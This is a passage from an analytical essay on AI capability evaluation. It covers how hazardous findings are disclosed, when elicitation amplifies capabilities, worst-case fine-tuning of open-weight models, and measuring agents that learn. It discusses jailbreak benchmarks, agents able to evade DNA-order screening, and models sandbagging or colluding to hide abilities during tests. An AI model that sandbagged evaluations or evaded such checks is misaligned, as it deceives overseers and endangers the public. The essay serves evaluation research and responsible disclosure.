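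These figures are one person's judgment, and the first range includes no effect. They also concern training details, which help people build a model, while a capability finding helps them use one. Someone could still apply the same approach to capability findings by choosing a later project, establishing which published findings it had used, and asking its developers how long they would have taken without those findings.

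### Current release practice

Without measurements, researchers have to judge each case themselves. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three biology tasks. Two, designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot, are common in ordinary research. The third tests whether an agent can get around the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. On all three, the models that didn't refuse scored higher than the median human expert.

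Liu and colleagues acknowledge that publishing such results creates an attention hazard, meaning it may alert people to a harmful possibility they hadn't considered. They left out the prompt for the screening task and concluded that the benefits of systematic safety testing outweighed the remaining risk. Major AI companies already use the benchmark before releasing models.

The screening task has no published protocol, which the paper suggests is why models did worst on it. The finding that agents could do part of this task was therefore new, and removing the prompt doesn't conceal it. This weakens the paper's reassurance that its tasks test capabilities already documented in public literature, which is true of the two ordinary tasks. The paper also reports which models refused the screening task. Companies need this information to fix weak safeguards, but it could also help an attacker choose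 a model.

Liu and colleagues suggest blocking screening evasion for everyone and offering tiered access to the other two capabilities. Under proposals they cite, accredited researchers could use sensitive capabilities after the provider verified their identity. OpenAI has used a similar approach in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company publicly announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold, but said it would initially limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

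MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has more detailed rules. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured how well AI systems resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a system's safeguards. They published in October under a system of graded release:

| Material | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | An overall grade for each system, and pooled results for each type of harm and attack | Each system's results by type of harm or attack |
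| Attacks | Broad categories | Exact prompts, templates and code |
| Scoring | The rubric, the rules and measured error rates | The judging models, their prompts and their thresholds |

Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They considered, for example, whether attackers mainly lack information or materials, since publishing information matters more if they lack information. Another reason for secrecy was that developers who can train on the exact prompts may improve their scores without making their systems any safer.

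Maple and colleagues withheld each system's results for individual types of harm because they couldn't yet give reliable margins of error. Although child sexual exploitation is a very sensitive category, MLCommons expects to publish those results in future because experts advised that they would help organisations that respond to such crimes.

They also recommend asking whether a piece of information only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone would need to exploit it. They are right to ask about uplift, but they answered the question through consultation, without testing how much each item would help. Outsiders also have to trust the reviewers. So far, the controlled access has included a review of the attacks by one of MLCommons' own member organisations.

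### The cryptography findings

The hardest recent case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described two results found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other concerned a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

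The company handled later findings very differently. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged those responsible for the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption that resists quantum computers.

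On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models wouldn't help anyone develop new attacks.

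The public therefore learned little beyond the news itself. Even that may help an attacker slightly, because it reveals that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and that AI models can find them. But the companies could hardly have kept this secret while asking everyone to replace their encryption early. They also reassured the public somewhat by explaining that the newer, quantum-resistant standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

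Outsiders can't check the findings. The best public confirmation comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the NSA had briefed the centre.

Keeping the methods secret is most useful while people still depend on the weak systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own weak systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer. The joint statement doesn't say whether or when the methods might become safe to publish.

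It is less clear whether the government also tried to slow the research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to stop this work and to limit any further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA was disputing such reports by December 8. The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause.

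Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that restricting disclosure is very different from slowing research. She considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, especially if people need time to fix them, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust modern cryptography because it has survived decades of open attempts to break it, and nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. If legitimate researchers slow down, she argues, adversaries may still find the same things.

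This is the opinion of an expert who has a commercial interest, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her in their statement, also have an interest in continuing their research. Still, both companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for her view that discoveries are hard to contain. The evidence is limited because it isn't clear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses. Both companies also have unusually strong models, and a group with weaker ones might need much longer to make similar discoveries.

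Her argument also doesn't fully justify the current arrangement. She bases confidence in cryptography on open scrutiny, which a restricted finding can't receive. Secrecy is probably acceptable for a few months while people replace vulnerable systems, but it becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts.

The companies' discovery dates would help to test her claim, but they are among the details the companies have decided not to publish. Secrecy at one company would have gained very little time if both found the same weakness within a few weeks of each other, but it could have gained much more if they found it a year apart.

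## Where evaluation ends and improvement begins

The tests that revealed the cryptographic weaknesses also produced methods that other people could use. People who think that discovery amplifies capabilities are generalizing from cases like this. Their argument has four premises:

1. Finding a hidden ability takes elicitation.
2. Elicitation leaves a reusable product, such as a prompt, a scaffold, a transcript or a new set of weights.
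3. Someone retains the product.
4. Using the product raises performance.

If all four are true of a discovery, then finding the ability has also amplified it.

### Testing the premises

Many discoveries need very little elicitation. In Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), an instruction to reason before answering was enough to fill an archive. But these abilities arguably weren't hidden. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports an example of a hidden ability. On a security test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. With a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. The first premise therefore holds for abilities that a plain prompt doesn't reveal, but probably not for most of the successes in an archive like ACD's.

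One objection to the second premise is that elicitation often produces nothing of lasting use. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. An evaluator who only samples 100 answers may end up with one correct transcript and no better method. But to amplify an ability, what elicitation produces only has to work on the same model and similar tasks, and sometimes a single transcript can do that. The institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, is also trying to make its methods more reusable. Its researchers now report results, including failures, in a consistent format so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

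Good evaluation practice calls for keeping more than the score, which counts against the obvious objection to the third premise, that an evaluator can record the score and delete everything else. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, offers guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and to record every change they tried, why they tried it and how it affected the results. Such a record comes close to a set of instructions for reproducing the elicited performance. Evaluators can limit who reads it, but they can't delete it all without making their results impossible to check.

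The evidence against the fourth premise is more substantial. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents store lessons from failed attempts without telling them the right answers. The lessons helped the agents complete some of the tasks they had failed, but rarely helped with new ones. Many of the lessons were wrong. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked on simulated household tasks, 31% of the updates that the researchers reviewed gave the wrong cause for the failure. But even agents given only lessons that people had verified did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons in four of five set-ups.

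The best reply is that, in the same experiments, lessons from successful attempts improved performance on new tasks considerably more than lessons from failed ones. A newly found capability is a success, so it should be the more useful kind of experience. And whether the method generalizes doesn't matter to someone who only wants to repeat the task the search found.

The four premises are better read as conditions for amplification than as proof that discovery always causes it. Evaluators have the most control over the third condition, because they can decide what to keep and who may use it.

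### Why evaluators elicit strongly

An evaluator who elicits less to avoid amplifying a model's capabilities risks making a dangerous model look safe. According to the AI Security Institute, research suggests that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. An evaluator who used only plain prompts could in effect be assessing a much weaker model than the one an attacker would use. The institute's techniques include giving the model tools, choosing the best of several answers and having copies of the model criticise one another. It also varies the elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of skill, specialist knowledge and computing power.

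Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two reasons for eliciting a model's capabilities. One is to estimate the most a human adversary could achieve with the model. Suppose 100 full-time contractors try to get dangerous performance from a model and fail. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists who would try the same thing, and they are probably more skilled, so the terrorists would probably fail too. If somebody later publishes a better scaffold, the contractors can repeat the test with it. But this works only while the developer controls the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them, and no team of contractors can stand in for everyone who does machine learning research.

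The other reason is that the model may do worse in a test than in real use, perhaps on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Prompting may not fix this, so a developer might fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. Even then, the training may miss the behaviour. Redwood Research imagines a developer who has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If colluding with other models is one of the test tasks, a model that sandbags only on that task could still hide its ability.

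Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can never establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound, but the two views are mostly compatible. A failed attempt by a strong team is evidence about what a weaker team could achieve, even if it doesn't reveal everything the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for human misuse, but they think current evaluators are very likely to miss important threats.

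They also point out that evaluators may need advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the weights. If an evaluator elicits more from a model than anyone else could, the evaluator will also, for a time, have a more capable system than anyone else.

Evaluators can sometimes estimate what elicitation would achieve without doing all of it. METR (2024) published guidelines that sort failures by how easy they would be to fix. If a model fails because it refuses or because the scaffold has a bug, the evaluator may count the attempt as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, the evaluator tries to improve it on a separate set of development tasks but counts any remaining failures on the final test as failures. The resulting score estimates what moderate effort could reach, but it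 depends partly on someone's judgment about what would be easy to fix. METR called its recommendations informed guesses, and at the time it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

### What the European code asks for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers providers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use elicitation that is at least state of the art, and to match both the people who might misuse the model and the ways others are expected to use it. The Code's examples include fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompt engineering. Signatories must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviours and the limits of the model's capabilities. A self-exploration loop would fit this description well.

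The Code also requires some retention. Before putting a model on the market, a provider must tell the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model's capabilities and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For signatories, the Code therefore comes close to requiring what the first and third premises of the argument describe.

The clearest limit on reuse is that providers may not train their models on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission. For the provider's own tests, the elicitation requirement sets a minimum effort but no maximum, and it doesn't cover what should happen to an elicited version afterwards. The security rules help somewhat, since they call for a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, which should include those of any copy fine-tuned for a test.

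It is harder to tell how much elicitation companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirement with what eight developers report about their practices. One entry, for example, records that a developer used flexible limits on the length of the model's work in cybersecurity tests.

### Fine-tuning a model to be as dangerous as possible

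OpenAI took strong elicitation unusually far before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Because anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, testing the released version would show little about what an attacker could turn it into. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch.

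The researchers used reinforcement learning in both biology and cybersecurity. The biology training combined specialist questions with web search practice, and it rewarded the model for answering instead of refusing. For cybersecurity, the model practised on problems from hacking competitions. The researchers kept the hardest problems for the final test and used a separate set to decide when to stop training.

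Biology scores rose substantially on many tests, in large part because the model was more willing to answer. On one test, the released model had scored zero only because it refused. The researchers also tested a version trained only to stop refusing, which helps to separate willingness from skill. They attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the web browser, which looks more like elicitation than creating new abilities. The model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

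The cybersecurity training was expensive but did very little to amplify the model's capabilities. Scores on the hardest competition problems rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The other methods the researchers tried, such as choosing the best of several possible actions, added at most four percentage points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which its earlier training was already meant to correct.

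OpenAI made the fine-tuned copies to find out whether it could safely release the ordinary version, and they were more capable than that version, at least in biology. Overall, they remained below OpenAI's o3 model, which the company had placed below its "High" risk threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the copies didn't reach that threshold either. This contributed to the decision to release the ordinary version.

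A real attacker might do better than Wallace and colleagues, who acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, their scaffolds were simple, and further pretraining might have added missing knowledge. They kept the fine-tuned weights private and published only a general description of the method, judging that the benefit of being open about the process outweighed the help the description might give an attacker.

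### Four ways to draw the line

We could judge whether OpenAI was evaluating a model or improving one by the evaluator's intention, or by whether the weights changed. Other possible tests are whether anyone kept what the evaluation produced, and whether the evaluator made more effort than a realistic user or attacker would.

The table applies these criteria to five cases, all of which begin as an attempt to measure a model:

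| Case | Intention | Change in weights | Retention | Unrealistic effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loop only adapts the difficulty of its tasks | Evaluation | Evaluation | Improvement, if the archive counts | Evaluation |
| The loop shows its archive to the subject | Evaluation | Evaluation | Improvement | Depends on the user |
| An evaluator fine-tunes a copy for a test, then deletes it | Evaluation | Improvement | Evaluation | Depends on the attacker |
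| The evaluator keeps the same copy | Evaluation | Improvement | Improvement | Depends on the attacker |
| The evaluator passes failures to the training team | Improvement from the handover | Improvement once training starts | Improvement | Evaluation |

Official guidance mostly uses intention to separate evaluation from improvement. The AI Security Institute and the International Network both describe elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing" a model's abilities in order to understand or measure them, so an evaluator can enhance a model and still be evaluating it. Intention does affect behaviour, because someone who only wants a measurement has less reason to keep improving the model once they have it. But outsiders can't observe intention, and one run can serve both purposes. It is also odd that an archive meant for measurement would count as evaluation however much it steadily improved the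 subject.

A change in the weights is much easier to verify, since anyone with both versions can compare them, but it is a poor test of amplification. Skill files can make a model much more reliable without changing its weights. A fine-tuned copy that the evaluator deletes after the evaluation would pass this test, even though nobody has a better model afterwards.

The effort criterion is about whether a test result is relevant. A million-dollar fine-tuning run tells us something about what a rich attacker could do with downloaded weights, but much less about what a private user could do by typing prompts into a closed model. The same run could therefore be a reasonable test of an open-weight model but an unrealistic test of a closed one. This criterion also treats the deleted copy and the kept copy alike, because the effort was the same.

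It is also hard to apply. In an early 2025 call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy listed as open questions how to quantify elicitation effort and which advances in elicitation should lead evaluators to retest a model. Barnett and Thiergart add that the full abilities of governments are classified, so outsiders can't know how much effort would match them. The line also shifts over time, because a scaffold that takes experts months to build may be free to download a year later.

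Retention is the only one of the four criteria that distinguishes the deleted copy from the kept one. It also counts passing failures to the training team as improvement. But almost every evaluator keeps some record, so a strict version would classify nearly all testing as improvement, including ACD, whose developers kept the archive.

A better version of this criterion would be based on what the retained material allows someone to do and who can get it. A bare score helps almost nobody perform the task. An archive of tasks with scoring programs helps a developer train a model, while a fine-tuned copy provides the capability directly. This makes the boundary a matter of degree, but the criterion tracks amplification more closely than the others do. The effort criterion is still useful for deciding whether the score is informative about a real risk.

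Improvement isn't necessarily bad. Lu and colleagues suggest that ACD's findings "could strongly inform future training or target fixes prior to user deployment". If a search finds a way around a model's safeguards, reporting it to the training team may make the model safer, while reporting mistakes in arithmetic will probably make the model more capable.

### Scores from a system that keeps changing

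A loop that learns while it tests also has a measurement problem, because the system it reports on changes during the run. Suppose an agent's success rate rises steadily from 20% to 60% over 1,000 equally difficult tasks. Its average is 40%, which was its true success rate only around the middle of the run. If the first 250 tasks were about law and the last 250 about biology, the report would show success rates of 25% for law and 55% for biology, even though the difference came entirely from the order of the tests.

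If the loop also adjusts task difficulty, the results might not show the subject's progress. If the scientist model always aims for tasks the subject solves half the time, the measured success rate would stay near 50% even if the subject had become far better.

The usual remedy is to test a frozen copy, which can use what it has learned but can't learn anything more. Studies of agents with memory already do this. In *EvoDisco* (2026), the agent can read its memory during the final test but can't add to it. *ManimAgent* (2026) describes an agent that makes educational animations, and gives the same set of tasks to copies frozen at four points as the memory grows. This prevents the order of the learning tasks from distorting the comparison.

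The most thorough version is a benchmark of simulated trading, described by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*. Each agent has five opportunities to update its stored notes or skills. The researchers freeze it before the first update and after each one, which gives six versions, and use read-only copies for testing. They then calculate two differences:

gain from learning = score of the learning agent − score of an agent that never updates

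gain from stored material = score with the material − score with the material switched off

The second difference shows whether the stored notes or skills are responsible for the gain. On new tasks similar to the old ones, one method, SkillOpt, scored higher than the agent that never updated. But switching off its stored skills barely changed its scores across the held-out tests, so the apparent gain may be partly due to chance.

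The benchmark also shows why one frozen copy isn't enough. Lin and colleagues compared nine methods with an agent that never updated. Seven scored higher than that agent on similar new tasks, but only four did when the researchers changed how the market data appeared or which opponents the agent faced. Some agents also lost abilities as they learned unrelated ones, so the best version may exist partway through a run. However, testing at each of the six points with the learning agent, the same agent without its stored material, and the agent that never updates would take 18 runs of every test task. The latest frozen copy also goes out of date as soon as the real system learns something new.

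Evaluators need to test frozen copies on held-out tasks, which the system has never practised on. Such tasks are widely used. The International Network recommends splitting a benchmark so that evaluators explore with a handful of items, tune their methods on 70–80%, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It calls failure to separate tuning from final testing one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

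Measuring improvement only on held-out tasks makes the result less precise. With 100 tasks and a success rate of about 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With only 25 tasks held out, it is about 20 points, so a fairly large improvement could go undetected.

Held-out tasks also have to differ from the practice tasks by the right amount. If they are too similar, the evaluator may teach the ability while trying to elicit it. Redwood Research points out that even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever a prompt contains "2024". Success after that kind of training is almost no evidence of what a model could do beforehand. Making the tasks less similar reduces this problem, but makes it easier for a model to sandbag on the test alone.

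A sensible compromise for a self-exploration loop would be to hold out whole task families, so that the subject never practises on a near copy of a test question. The evaluator would have to set these families aside before the run, perhaps using a different scientist model to write the tasks. This is a proposal, since the published experiments with frozen memories mostly use tasks that people chose or designed.

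Reporting separate scores before and after learning is also established practice, as in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. This at least doubles the testing, and the difference between the two scores can mislead if the first was low because of refusals or a confusing answer format. A third score, for a version trained only to stop refusing and use the right format, would show how much of the gain came from fixing those problems. OpenAI did something similar with a version trained only to stop refusing.

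Parts of a complete log of retained material are already in use. The International Network asks evaluators to label each log with its purpose and settings, and the European Code calls for the register of stored weights. A fuller version, so far only proposed, would list every prompt, skill file, transcript and fine-tuned copy kept after the evaluation, the people or teams able to use each one, and every transfer to a training team. Outsiders could then apply the retention criterion without guessing anyone's intentions. But a log containing the transcripts would also be reusable, so the list and the material would need separate access rules.

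Companies already limit access to some elicited versions of their models, as OpenAI did when it kept its fine-tuned weights private, but this prevents outsiders from checking the results. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* partly addresses this by calling for providers to give independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. That makes the evidence more trustworthy, but each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak.

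OpenAI has promised not to release its fine-tuned copies. A stricter rule would require a company to delete such a copy once outsiders had checked the results. Deletion would protect against later theft, but anyone who still had the training data and settings could rebuild the copy for roughly the cost of the original run. To undo the amplification, a company would also have to restrict the data and settings, and then nobody could repeat the evaluation.
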